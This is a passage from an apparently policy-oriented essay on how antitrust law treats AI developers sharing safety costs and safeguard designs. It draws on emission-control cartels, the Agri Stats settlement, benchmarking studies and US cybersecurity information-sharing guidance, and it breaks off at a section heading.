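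That definition expressly covers unpublished technical information for "lowering the cost of" a device. This phrase refers to know-how, such as a cheaper way to build a filter, but the definition's general wording is broad enough to cover a carmaker's confidential figures for what each device cost to make. The agreements the government alleged did not include exchanging such figures, and almost all the reports on the list are about engineering. One from June 1969 is titled "Effective and Economic Control of Auto Emissions".

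The decree also barred the carmakers from making joint statements to regulators about whether they could meet a proposed standard, unless the regulator had authorised it. Regulators relied on the industry's own estimates of what was technically possible. Companies that had discussed their estimates with each other could all give the same pessimistic answer, and a regulator would have had no way to identify a company that could do better.

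The two temporary bans, on sharing restricted information and on joint statements, were to expire after ten years unless the government obtained an extension. It asked for one in 1978. The trial judge first agreed, then changed his mind because he thought the energy crisis had made cooperation between carmakers more valuable. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider because he had relied on too broad a view of the public interest. The Justice Department and the carmakers then agreed to end the bans, but the judge set that deal aside. According to *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1981), the department had skipped legally required procedures, including explaining the change and inviting public comment.

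The final version, which took effect in November 1982, dropped the ban on exchanging information but still barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing a device or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install it. The court also ordered their trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of the reports on the list, so the regulator could finally read what the companies had been telling one another. The government's priorities may have changed by then for reasons unrelated to competition, but the ban on agreements proved separable from the ban on exchanging information.

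People who breathed the polluted air had little success in court. Twenty-two states, along with cities, counties and individuals, asked for an order requiring the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suits in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). It reasoned that antitrust remedies exist to repair competition, and the states had conceded that their harm was environmental and that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy". A city hit by a cyberattack because AI developers had agreed on weak safeguards might face the same obstacle, even if it could prove the agreement.

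### Truck makers and the price of cleaner engines

In July 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2,926,499,000, more than three times what it later fined the carmakers. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* lists the cartel's members as MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF. Together they made about 90% of the medium and heavy trucks produced in Europe, and MAN was not fined because it reported the others, according to Fortune (2016).

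The truck makers had colluded for 14 years on their list prices, on when they would introduce the engine technology that successive European emission standards required, and on how they would pass its cost on to customers. *Scania AB, Scania CV AB, Scania Deutschland GmbH v European Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment on an appeal by another truck maker, describes the infringement in the same terms. EUbusiness reports that the collusion was not aimed at evading the standards. Hauliers still got engines that met the standards, but could not count on manufacturers competing to sell them cleaner ones early.

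The agreement on passing on costs let manufacturers add the full amount of a safety expense to their prices. Suppose a cleaner engine adds €5,000 to the cost of building a truck. A manufacturer that doesn't know what its rivals will do might raise its price by only €3,000, for fear of losing orders. If they all agree to add the full €5,000, each customer pays €2,000 more per truck and no manufacturer loses business to the others.

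The truck makers kept the arrangement going by exchanging information. Until 2004 their senior managers met in person, sometimes at trade fairs, and afterwards their German subsidiaries generally exchanged information electronically, according to CCJ's *European Commission slams truck maker cartel for price fixing*. Costs were therefore much more central to this case than to the two about cars. But the truck makers seem to have discussed what to charge customers for the technology more than what it cost each company to produce.

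AI developers could run into the same problem without reducing safety. In the earlier example, Alder's filters cost it 50 cents per million tokens. If Alder told Birch this figure and both then added a 50-cent "safety charge" to their prices, a prosecutor would see a likely price-fixing case, however good the filters were. Even if each company decided on the charge independently, the exchange would give the prosecutor evidence of an agreement. Developers who discuss the cost of safeguards would therefore be wise not to mention how they will recover it.

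### Alford's warning to AI developers

By September 2026, leaders of several AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most powerful models, and antitrust lawyers were discussing whether it would be legal. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and formerly the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, raised the opposite possibility, an agreement that would make AI less safe. He said that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of collusion on quality, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. Clubic, which paraphrases his remark in French, cites the European car case alongside it as an example.

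Alford had been forced out of the department the year before, after he publicly criticised its approval of a merger, so his view is not a statement of government policy. He was also describing only an agreement to withhold safeguards. Alder and Birch would fit his description if they promised each other not to use a filter against biological weapons requests. If they only told each other what such a filter cost, and both later dropped it, a plaintiff would first have to show that the exchange had led them to do so.

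European enforcers would not have to prove that rivals had promised each other anything. The Commission treated the carmakers' common understanding on AdBlue consumption as part of the infringement, but the infringement also included their agreement on tanks. Neither the Commission nor the Justice Department has shown, in any of these three cases, that exchanging information on safety costs would be illegal if the companies had agreed on nothing else.

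### How well the comparison fits

European law set an emission limit that all the carmakers knew, so they could all understand what doing no more than necessary meant. AI developers have no comparable limit. The rules that apply to them are patchier and rarely specify how well a safeguard must work, such as what share of dangerous requests a filter may let through. This would make it even harder for developers to agree on how far to hold back.

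Collusion between AI developers could also do more harm because there is no legal minimum for safety. A carmaker could not lawfully sell a car that failed the emission test, so collusion could remove only the emission cleaning beyond what the limit required. AI developers that coordinated could lower safety much further before they broke any rule.

The lack of an agreed measure of AI safety protects customers less than it seems to. The German carmakers agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could drive between refills, rather than on an amount of nitrogen oxides. Both were easy to check and only loosely related to clean air. AI developers could similarly agree on the length of outside testing before a release. If every developer stopped after two weeks, that would limit their testing whether or not anyone could measure what a third week would have found.

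A carmaker can measure the tank in a rival's car, but nobody outside an AI company can see how long its staff tested a model or how much computing power they used. AI developers that wanted to enforce a limit on testing would therefore depend on private information much more than the German carmakers did. Exchanged spending and staffing figures played almost no part in the German case, but they could be the main way for AI developers to check that everyone was holding back. In this respect, the car case probably understates the risk of sharing cost data.

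How well the comparison works also depends on what customers want. Drivers benefit directly from refilling a tank less often, so carmakers had a commercial reason to fit larger ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September that AI companies also have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, Clubic reports. If he is right, an agreement to weaken safeguards would suppress real competition, and Alford's warning would apply directly.

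Zuckerberg's argument works best for dangers that customers notice. Developers may drop a safeguard that customers don't reward, even without agreeing to do so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that commercial pressure could cause such a race to the bottom on safety.

Under the Justice Department's theory of 1969, developers could compete even on safeguards that customers won't pay for. A developer with an effective filter that used unusually little computing power could show it to regulators and urge them to require the same performance from everyone. Its rivals would then have to catch up or buy a licence. Anthropic's reduction in the computing power its classifiers need is the sort of advance that might support this strategy. The strategy is less likely to work if developers privately compare how much their safeguards reduce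 capability, because each would learn whether a rival was close to a breakthrough. They could also agree to tell a regulator that strong filters need 20% of computing power when one of them had built one that needed 1%.

One weakness of this theory is that the Justice Department never had to prove it. AI regulators might not raise their standards whenever one company did better. Private comparison could also speed up the spread of cheap filters, if companies invested in catching up once they learned how far behind they were.

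No authority seems to have brought a case against AI developers for sharing safety costs. Antitrust lawyers' discussion in September concerned the proposed slowdown, and Clubic treated a federal investigation of even that as hypothetical. It warned that such an investigation could last several years, require millions of pages of documents, lead the government to seize the devices of several hundred employees, and still find no wrongdoing. The grand jury that examined the American carmakers in the 1960s ended similarly, but the government sued them anyway, and the restrictions they accepted lasted more than a decade.

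## Benchmarking safety costs: uses, effects and safer forms

Benchmarking means comparing one's own figures with those of other firms to judge or improve them, and companies routinely do it without forming cartels. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) found that 87.6% of the human resources managers it surveyed used figures on market pay to set salaries. Consultants and trade associations also survey whole industries on output, costs and revenue, according to *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), a submission to the American antitrust agencies by the American Action Forum, a think tank. AI developers could commission a similar survey of safety costs.

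### What a comparison could do for safety

Safety teams struggle to defend their budgets because nobody can point to the accidents their work prevented. Suppose Alder's safety team asks for 12% of the company's computing power and its finance director offers 8%. Neither can prove what the right figure is. If the team can show that other developers average 10%, the finance director has to explain why Alder needs less protection than they do. Such a comparison might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, since managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. But if the average turned out to be 6%, the finance director could use it to argue against the team's request.

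Comparing costs can also expose waste. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model, and it estimates that its newer ones add about 1%. If a developer whose safeguards still added 20% learned that a rival's added only 1% for similar protection, it would know that a cheaper method existed, even without knowing how it worked. It could then look for one itself or offer to buy a licence.

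To find waste this way, developers have to compare both cost and protection. If Alder's filters add 12.5% to its costs and stop 95% of attacks, while Birch's add 5% and stop 60%, Alder may be buying more protection. A survey of costs alone would make Birch look efficient and might persuade Alder to copy it.

In its case against Agri Stats, a company that pooled data for meat producers, the U.S. Justice Department accepts that shared information can help inefficient firms improve, but adds that firms have less reason to invest in better methods if rivals can quickly imitate them. The government published the court papers in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026).

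Customers, investors, insurers and governments could use a comparison to spot laggards. If one developer devoted 2% of its computing power to safety while others devoted 8% or more, these outsiders could ask it to explain the gap. They need more disclosure than safety teams do. A safety team can argue from an anonymous average, but outsiders can't use one to tell which developers lag behind.

### How people and companies react to an average

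People who learn the average often move towards it, including those who were doing better than average. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested this on 290 households in San Marcos, California, three of which withdrew. They read each household's electricity meter, then twice left a message on the door with the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. On half the messages, chosen at random, they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more. The table gives average daily use, in kilowatt-hours, before the experiment and in the week after the first message.

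| Households | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| 79 below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| 63 above average | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| 81 below average | Comparison and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Without the faces, the heavy users together saved about 78 kilowatt-hours a day and the light users together used about 70 more, so the neighbourhood saved almost nothing. With the faces, the heavy users saved about 108 and the light users used about 19 more. Over the next three weeks, the light users who had seen only the comparison were still using about 1 kilowatt-hour a day more than at the start, while those who had also seen happy faces had returned to their starting level.

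The evidence that the message made light users use more electricity is weaker than it appears in the paper's summary. Every household received some message, and households that use unusually little electricity in one fortnight often use more in the next anyway. A fairer test compares light users whose messages had happy faces with those whose messages didn't, since both groups had the same tendency to rebound. Judging from the published test results, the gap between them in the first week was only about 1.4 times its standard error (a measure of how much a result varies by chance), so it could easily be due to chance. In the following weeks the gap was about twice its standard error, which is more convincing.

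Larger trials support using comparisons to save energy. In a 2018 retrospective on the experiment, Schultz and colleagues describe Opower, a company that sends households reports combining a neighbourhood comparison with a sign of approval. Across more than 100 deployments, in which a randomly chosen group received no reports, average savings ranged from 2% to 5%. But a later analysis of the data found that some politically conservative households used more energy after seeing the comparison, presumably because they didn't identify with the people they were supposed to imitate. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless might ignore their average for a similar reason.

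Cullen and colleagues found the same movement towards the middle in companies' starting salaries. The largest payroll processor in the United States had launched an online tool that showed clients the typical salary for a given job title. The researchers compared the starting salaries of people hired between January 2017 and March 2020 at 586 firms that gained access to the tool and 1,419 similar firms that didn't. The processor's sales staff had approached clients in a fairly arbitrary order, so the researchers could compare firms that got the tool earlier with those that got it later. They also checked that salaries at the firms they compared had followed similar trends beforehand.

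Starting salaries for jobs that firms looked up differed from the market median by 19.8% on average before the firms gained access to the tool and by 14.9% afterward, a drop of about a quarter. There was no similar drop for jobs that the firms never looked up, or at firms without the tool. Firms that would have paid above the median cut their offers, and firms that would have paid below it raised theirs.

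The estimated change in average pay was −0.2% or +1.7%, depending on the comparison group, and neither estimate differed reliably from zero. In low-skill jobs, pay rose by 5% to 6.7%, and new employees seemed more likely to stay for a year. The tool also reduced the spread of salaries by 40% in low-skill jobs, compared with about 15% in high-skill jobs, where employers have more information about each candidate. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2026, according to Cullen and colleagues' listing.

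### What carries over to safety budgets

Neither study concerns company spending to protect other people, so both are indirect evidence about safety budgets. In both, those above and below the average moved toward it. Suppose four developers devote 6%, 8%, 10% and 16% of their computing power to safety, an average of 10%. If each moved a quarter of the way to the average, they would devote 7%, 8.5%, 10% and 14.5%, and the average would stay at 10%.

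The total could still fall. If the most careful developer had 1,000 units of computing power and the other three had 500 each, the four would devote 280 units to safety at first and 272.5 afterwards. If only the most careful developer moved, the total would fall to 265.

Whether the public would lose depends on the kind of safety work. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the developer with the weakest filters, so an improvement at the 6% company might help the public more than the cut at the 16% company hurts it. But one company's discovery about how to control very advanced models can help everyone, so a cut at the company that does most of this research would harm the public.

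Companies also have different reasons for raising pay than for lowering it. An employer that pays too little notices when candidates turn it down, and in the payroll study the firms that raised pay for low-skill jobs seem to have kept their staff longer. Cullen and colleagues explain their results with a model in which firms don't know what others offer. Some offer too little because they underestimate the competition, and they raise their offers when they see a benchmark, so average pay rises. The model assumes very many small firms, none of which can influence wages on its own.

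A handful of AI developers doesn't fit that assumption, and a developer that spends too little on safety may not notice until an accident happens. Since customers can't see privately shared budgets, commercial pressure mostly pushes safety spending down. The salary study probably makes a private comparison of safety costs look safer than it is.

On the other hand, safety budgets resemble high-skill pay more than low-skill pay, because developers differ in their models, their customers and what they count as safety. A company that understood these differences might give the average little weight. The electricity experiment also suggests that approval can keep good performers from slipping, so a survey organiser could tell developers above the average that they were doing well. But the light users in San Marcos lost no money by keeping their electricity use low, whereas a developer would have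 to give up a saving of millions of dollars.

### Safer surveys and the lost safety zone

Lawyers usually advise rivals who want to compare costs to use a survey with several precautions. A third party collects the answers, so that no company sees another's. It waits until the data are no longer current and reports only averages or totals. It may also publish the results, so that customers and workers learn as much as the companies.

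A third party offers little protection if it passes on the sensitive data. Mayer Brown reports that in February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. In May a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division said that "software cannot launder collusion".

American companies once had official assurance for surveys of this kind. In 1993 the agencies issued policy statements for the health care industry that included safety zones for information exchanges, and they expanded the zones in 1996. The statements also influenced other industries, according to the American Action Forum. Cullen and colleagues note that the agencies withdrew the zone covering salary surveys in 2023 because they worried about anticompetitive effects.

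Since then, companies have had to infer the limits from court decisions and settlements. The American Action Forum wants a new safety zone that sets a minimum number of participating firms, a maximum share for any one of them, or both, and a recommended delay before anyone releases data. It also asks the agencies to say what a third party may do with the raw figures it collects. The agencies later extended the April deadline for comments on new guidance to 21 May 2026. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that most early commenters wanted guidance but disagreed about what it should contain. Some asked for clearer examples and, in some cases, safe harbours.

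A new safety zone would help with wages and production costs, but it might not suit safety spending, because an organiser can prevent firms from identifying one another and still give each firm a reason to move its spending towards the average.

### How Agri Stats ran its exchange

In the Agri Stats case, the US government challenged the exchange of survey data itself, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls a rare theory for the agencies to pursue. Like the suit against Exxon over pay data, the case didn't depend on proof that anyone had agreed to fix prices.

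Agri Stats, founded in 1985 in Indiana, collected figures on costs, output and prices directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the data, converted them to common measures and sent them back in reports that ran to hundreds of pages. Some arrived weekly with data 6 to 13 days old, others monthly with data 30 to 60 days old. The reports usually identified the companies and plants that took part, and many ranked them. A processor had to contribute data on all its plants to receive any reports, and Agri Stats refused to sell them to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers.

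According to the complaint, the processors used the reports to avoid competing. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to expand, because Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". An executive at Smithfield, a pork producer, summed up Agri Stats' consulting advice as "Just raise your price".

The sales reports compared the price of each of a processor's products with the national average and with the price that the top quarter of sellers got. They also showed how much more money the processor would make by matching each of those prices. The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports showed to be low as to cut prices that the reports showed to be high. He would have expected the two to be about equally likely in an ordinary competitive market.

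After controlling for other influences on prices, Rysman also found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, when processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats started reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. These estimates come from one side of the case and were not tested at trial.

The salary tool and the Agri Stats sales reports both told firms how they compared with others, but only the salary tool moved firms above and below the middle toward it equally. Meat sellers gained from higher prices whenever their rivals charged them too, so they mostly raised theirs. Employers who offered too little risked losing workers, so some raised their offers. Safety costs are more like meat prices in this respect, except that developers profit by lowering them.

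Agri Stats also solved the problem that misled Alder and Birch, which reported different totals for identical safety work. Its staff spent two or three weeks fitting each new processor's accounts to the common system. A useful survey of safety spending would need similar work, which would also make the figures more dangerous. The Justice Department regards reliable data as riskier because rivals who trust the numbers can coordinate more easily. Agri Stats' audits made it hard for processors to hide or falsify anything, which reduced the distrust that usually weakens a cartel.

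Developers should be careful about linking pay to how their safety costs compare with rivals'. Some meat processors based executive bonuses on how their profit margin ranked against competitors' instead of on total profit, which the government said tended to keep prices high across the industry. If a developer paid its managers a bonus for having a lower safety overhead than its rivals, they would have a reason to cut that overhead.

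### The settlement of 2026

The government sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined. The parties filed a settlement on 7 May 2026, in which Agri Stats admitted nothing. A federal court in Minnesota gave it final approval, as Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* on 11 September. The settlement lasts ten years, though the government can ask to end it after seven, and Agri Stats must pay for a monitor the government chooses.

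Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and advising processors on pricing. It may still report production, labour and cost data, but in most cases only as averages or totals. The Justice Department therefore treated prices as too dangerous for Agri Stats to circulate even as averages, and costs as acceptable with precautions. The department made an exception for the price reports of a subsidiary that already sold less detailed figures to everyone. To add a new product to those reports, the subsidiary needs at least five processors, none with more than half of sales, and requests from three meat buyers.

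Someone organising a survey of AI developers might use the settlement as a template, since there is no safety zone to follow. The table shows how the settlement's main terms for cost data would work if the four developers took part.

| Term | Requirement for Agri Stats | Effect on a survey of four AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least three companies, none with more than 70% of the data | Four developers of similar size would pass |
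| Averages by quarter of the ranking | At least three plants in each quarter | Out of reach if each developer counts once, since it takes 12 |
| Age of data | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions | A yearly budget would still be in force |
| Anonymity | No names, rankings or number of contributors | Participants could probably guess who took part |
| Access | Anyone in the US can buy the reports, at no more than small processors pay on average | Customers, employees and journalists could read the survey |

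The rules on contributors and quarters apply only to reports that cover at least half of American sales in a segment. A survey of the leading developers would probably meet that threshold. These terms are workable in the meat industry because it has many plants, but there are few AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covered only nine.

The minimum ages for shared data are also too short for safety budgets. The Justice Department notes that data several months old can still be current if firms renew contracts only once or twice a year. In the earlier calculation, an understanding to keep safety low could survive a lag of up to four quarters in detecting a breach, even in a fast-changing market, and developers would detect one far sooner from figures 45 days old. Figures more than a year old would be much less useful for policing such an understanding, but a safety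 team could still quote them in an argument about its budget.

Critics think the settlement is too weak even for the meat industry. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, objects that Agri Stats can keep sending consultants to competing processors, restricted only by a promise not to advise on prices, which the group calls unenforceable. AI developers would have a similar problem with outside evaluators who test several companies' models. An evaluator who knew how long Birch tested a model and what the testing cost might accidentally reveal it while advising Alder.

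### How an average can expose one developer

When few developers take part in a survey, the average can reveal a figure that one of them never published. Suppose a consultant surveys the four developers and tells each that the average share of computing power devoted to safety is 10%. The developer at 16% knows that four took part, so it can work out that the four figures add up to 40 and the other three to 24. If two of those three have already published their figures, 6% and 8%, the remaining developer must be at 10%.

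That developer published nothing and the consultant kept its answer secret, yet a rival now knows its exact figure. Without the two published figures, the rival would have known only that the other three averaged 8%. In general, if *n* developers average *A*, and a rival already knows figures that add up to *K*, the *m* developers it doesn't know about must average

(*nA* − *K*)/*m*.

When *m* is 1, the formula gives that developer's figure exactly. A rule that counts contributors, like the one for Agri Stats, is therefore too lenient when some of them publish their own figures. The organiser should count only contributors whose figures are still secret, and there are so few frontier developers that this count may be too low.

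Weighting the average by size can also expose the largest company. Suppose three developers supply 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, which the Agri Stats limit allows, and the weighted average is 10%. If the middle developer's own figure is 8%, it can subtract its 1.6 points from the average, leaving 8.4 for the other two. Even if it knows only that the smallest developer's figure is between 0% and 20%, it can work out that the largest's is between about 9.1% and 12%.

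Comparing repeated surveys can also help reveal one company's figure. If a fifth developer joined the original four and the simple average rose from 10% to 12%, the total would have risen from 40 to 60, putting the newcomer at about 20% unless the others had changed their figures at the same time. Agri Stats can no longer report how many companies took part, which makes this calculation harder, but people who work in AI would usually know when a competitor joined.

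Rounding works better. If the consultant reported the average of the four to the nearest whole percentage, the 16% developer could only narrow the unknown figure to between 8% and 12%. If the consultant rounded to the nearest 5%, a reported 10% could mean an average from 7.5% to 12.5%, and the unknown figure could be from 0% to 20%. The developer at 16% would still learn that it was above the average, and the one at 6% that it was below.

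Rounding therefore preserves the main use of the survey while making it nearly useless for checking on a particular rival. It does not reduce the temptation to cut, because the developer at 16% still learns enough to justify a smaller budget. An organiser could instead report the average for the quarter of developers with the highest figures, to encourage the others to raise theirs, as the Agri Stats sales reports did with prices. With four developers, that quarter would be one company, so the survey would publish its exact figure.

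### Private exchange, publication or a regulator

The organiser also has to decide who receives the results. A private survey gives safety teams and engineers what they need but leaves out customers, who might reward a careful developer. The Justice Department objected to the same imbalance in the meat industry, where only sellers knew how their prices compared. A business customer who didn't know that its AI supplier spent half as much on safety as other developers couldn't ask for better protection or a lower price.

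Publication corrects the imbalance, though it also informs rivals. The Danish authorities published concrete makers' actual prices by name, and prices rose. The American settlement requires Agri Stats to sell averages to anyone and protects the identity of contributors. An anonymous average is less useful for coordination than the Danish figures, but it is also little help to a customer choosing between Alder and Birch.

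Named figures would be more useful to customers, who, unlike the Danish builders, don't already know them. Publishing them could then increase safety spending, but it could also lead developers to relabel ordinary work as safety work unless an auditor checked the figures against a common definition.

A developer could also publish its own figures without waiting for a survey, and if it acted alone, it would not be making an agreement with its rivals. If members of a trade association agreed to publish next year's budgets, a plaintiff could still argue that they were using the public announcement to share their plans with one another.

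Reports to a regulator come closest to giving the benefits of comparison without the risks. If each developer reported its spending, staffing and the measured cost of its safeguards to a government office, officials could apply one definition to all of them and see which ones lag behind, while rivals would learn nothing about one another. Officials could also test the claim that a strong filter is too expensive, unless the developers had agreed beforehand to give a pessimistic answer, as the American carmakers may have done in the 1960s.

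Developers would want the office to keep their figures confidential, and the Agri Stats settlement offers a model. Officials and the monitor may share what they obtain from Agri Stats only with the court, the federal government and the participating states, except in cases such as legal proceedings. The company can mark commercial information as confidential to protect it from public records requests, normally for ten years, which is far longer than a safety budget would need.

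A regulator that knows every developer's figures can also choose what to tell each of them. It could tell the developer at 6% that it spends too little and the one at 16% that its spending is welcome, without giving either the average. The developer at 16% would then have no average to drop towards. Nobody knows how well this would work, because every household in San Marcos that saw a face also saw the average. The regulator would also have to avoid naming a sufficient amount, since developers could treat it as the most they needed to spend.

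## How sharing costs differs from sharing safeguard designs

A developer that learns from a survey that its filters cost more than average still doesn't know how to build cheaper ones. For that it needs a safeguard design, meaning the technical details of a protection, such as a classifier's structure, training data and tests. Suppose Alder invents a cheaper filter. Its rival Birch could build the same filter if Alder shared the design. Knowing only the filter's yearly cost wouldn't let Birch build it, but would help Birch predict what Alder will charge and how much protection Alder will pay for.

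### Opposite effects on an understanding to hold back

In the earlier model, an understanding between two rivals to keep safety low can last if both put enough weight, δ, on next quarter's profit:

δᵏ ≥ 1 − c/s.

Sharing cost figures regularly shortens k, the number of quarters before a rival responds, while sharing designs can lower c, the quarterly cost of high safety. Suppose Alder and Birch each have half of an idea for a cheaper filter, and pooling the halves cuts each developer's cost of high safety from $40 million a quarter to $10 million. In the table, s, the profit from customers won while the rival is lax, is set at $80 million.

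| What Alder and Birch share | Cost of high safety (c) | Quarters before the rival responds (k) | Smallest δ at which both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40m | 4 | 0.84 |
| Quarterly cost figures | $40m | 1 | 0.50 |
| The design | $10m | 4 | 0.97 |
| The design and quarterly cost figures | $10m | 1 | 0.88 |

Sharing cost figures makes it easier for the developers to hold back, while sharing the safeguard design makes it harder. If they share both, holding back is slightly harder than if they share nothing, but only because this design saves so much. A design that cut the cost by less than about two-thirds would not offset the closer monitoring that shared cost figures allow.

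Sharing designs can also help when developers have no understanding with each other. If high safety cost Birch $40 million a quarter and won it customers worth only $30 million, Birch would drop its safeguards whatever it knew about Alder's spending. With a design that cut the cost to $10 million, it would keep them. Alder may not want to share such a design, though, because customers who had left Birch for Alder's safer product might go back. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to license the designs that customers value most or keep them to themselves. They lose less by giving away a biological weapons filter, which few customers pay for, but a rival may not bother to run one unless it is very cheap.

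Sharing designs can also weaken competition, because a developer gains less from inventing improvements if it gives them all to its rivals. The Justice Department used this argument against the American carmakers in 1969. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for more joint research in its comments on the American agencies' planned guidance. Rivals learn from a company's publications and former employees, so the company can't keep the whole benefit of its research and invests less than would be best for society. ICLE cites studies that found higher research spending among European manufacturers that cooperated, although those firms may have cooperated because they already did more research.

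The most important factor is probably whether the companies stay free to use what they learn. Alder and Birch could pool their research and still compete to be the first to put it into a product, unlike the American carmakers, who had allegedly given one another a veto over finished devices.

### What a rival can work out from a design

A rival can to some extent calculate a safeguard's cost from its design, which weakens the distinction between sharing designs and sharing costs. If Alder's design includes the number of arithmetic operations the filter performs per token, Birch can multiply that by what an operation costs on its own chips to get a rough estimate of what Alder spends on filtering per token. To estimate Alder's profit margin, Birch would also need to know how much computing Alder's main model uses, which the design of a separate filter needn't include.

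Some safeguard designs give clues about the main model. A probe reads the model's internal values and typically has one weight for each value it reads, so Birch could learn from a working copy of Alder's probe how many values there are in the layers the probe reads. That number hints at the model's size and therefore at what it costs to run. Alder could describe the probe on an open model instead, as Anthropic's researchers did when they used Google's Gemma to illustrate how little computing a probe needs.

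Even a good estimate of the computing involved leaves Alder's profit margin uncertain. Suppose Birch estimates that answering and filtering cost Alder $4.50 per million tokens, but Alder's chips could be up to 30% cheaper or more expensive to run than Birch assumes. At a price of $10, Alder's profit margin could be anything from 41.5% to 68.5%. In the earlier example, Alder disclosed its own cost and overhead, so Birch could calculate that the margin was exactly 55%.

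A design also leaves out decisions that affect the cost figure, such as how strict the company makes the filter and which traffic it checks. If Alder halved the share of conversations it screened, Birch would see the change in Alder's cost figure for the next quarter but not in the design Alder shared last year.

A safeguard design can reveal more than a cost figure does if the product it protects is still secret. If Alder sent Birch a filter for an unannounced video model, Birch would learn that the model was coming. Developers should treat a design for an unreleased product more like a business plan, or wait to share it until the product is on sale.

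### Adopting a design without seeing the bill

An engineer won't spend months building a filter without knowing whether it will add 1% or 24% to the cost of running a model, or whether it will refuse too many harmless questions. A rival that copied Anthropic's first prototype from the design alone would have learned that it was impractical only after building it. Developers who want others to adopt a safeguard therefore have to share some information about its costs.

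A developer adopting another's safeguard needs to estimate its own costs, and the inventor's bill is a poor guide to them. Suppose Alder's filter costs Alder 50 cents per million tokens, but Birch's chips cost half as much to run. Birch would pay 25 cents, half what Alder's bill suggests. Birch could estimate its costs better from the number of operations the filter performs.

Other neutral measures include the memory the filter needs, the delay it adds on a named chip and the share of a public set of harmless questions that it refuses. Ratios are also useful. Anthropic's researchers published the computing cost of their newer classifiers as a fraction of the older ones' cost, which showed the relative saving without revealing either system's cost in dollars.

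Labour is harder to convert into a neutral unit. An adopter may reasonably want to know that six engineers took four months to build a filter, and this figure resembles part of a safety headcount. But it describes one finished project, so a rival can't easily use it to predict how many engineers the filter's developer will employ next year.

### The line in American policy

In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies that feared breaking antitrust law by warning one another about hackers. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* uses the example of a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software. A company that receives one can use it to block the attack. The agencies thought such technical information was unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce quality. They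 contrasted it with "recent, current, and future prices, cost data, or output levels", which rivals could use to coordinate.

Under the statement, the agencies apply the rule of reason and consider the purpose of an exchange, the nature of the information and the likely harm to competition. As in their 2000 guidelines, they treat information on current operations and future plans as more worrying than historical information.

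A threat signature is much narrower than a safeguard design, so the statement only indirectly supports sharing designs. The Justice Department's letters reviewing particular plans give more direct support. In one, the Department of Justice (2000) replied to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. The institute wanted its members to exchange security best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and it ruled out any discussion of equipment prices or recommendations of particular suppliers.

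The department did not object. According to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, it relied on the institute's bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The department added that the exchange could help competition if members found cheaper ways to protect themselves and customers shared the savings. Sharing ways to cut security costs therefore counted in the plan's favour, though the department did not say that members could tell one another what they spent. The ban on discussing future innovation is important for AI developers because a new safeguard may itself be a product improvement that customers would choose.

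A second letter covered designs and costs more explicitly. In October 2014 the Department of Justice (2014) announced that it would not challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could report cyberattacks to one another. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014) explains that members submitted reports anonymously and could include both attack details and solutions. They had to certify that they would not exchange cost data before using the platform's forum. A member could therefore explain how it had stopped an attack but not what the defence had cost. A similar platform for AI safeguards would have fewer members, so it would be easier for them to guess who had written an anonymous report.

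Lawyers have started to apply the 2014 statement to AI. Mondaq likens sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to sharing cybersecurity information. It considers discussions of training investment, release timing and model capabilities closer to sharing competitively sensitive information. A safety budget is more like training investment than like a defensive technique. Stanley Woodward of the DOJ alluded to the statement when he invited AI developers to bring him their concerns. But the agencies have withdrawn the 2000 guidelines that the statement quotes, so companies can't be sure how much of the statement's reasoning the agencies still accept.

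### The act of 2015

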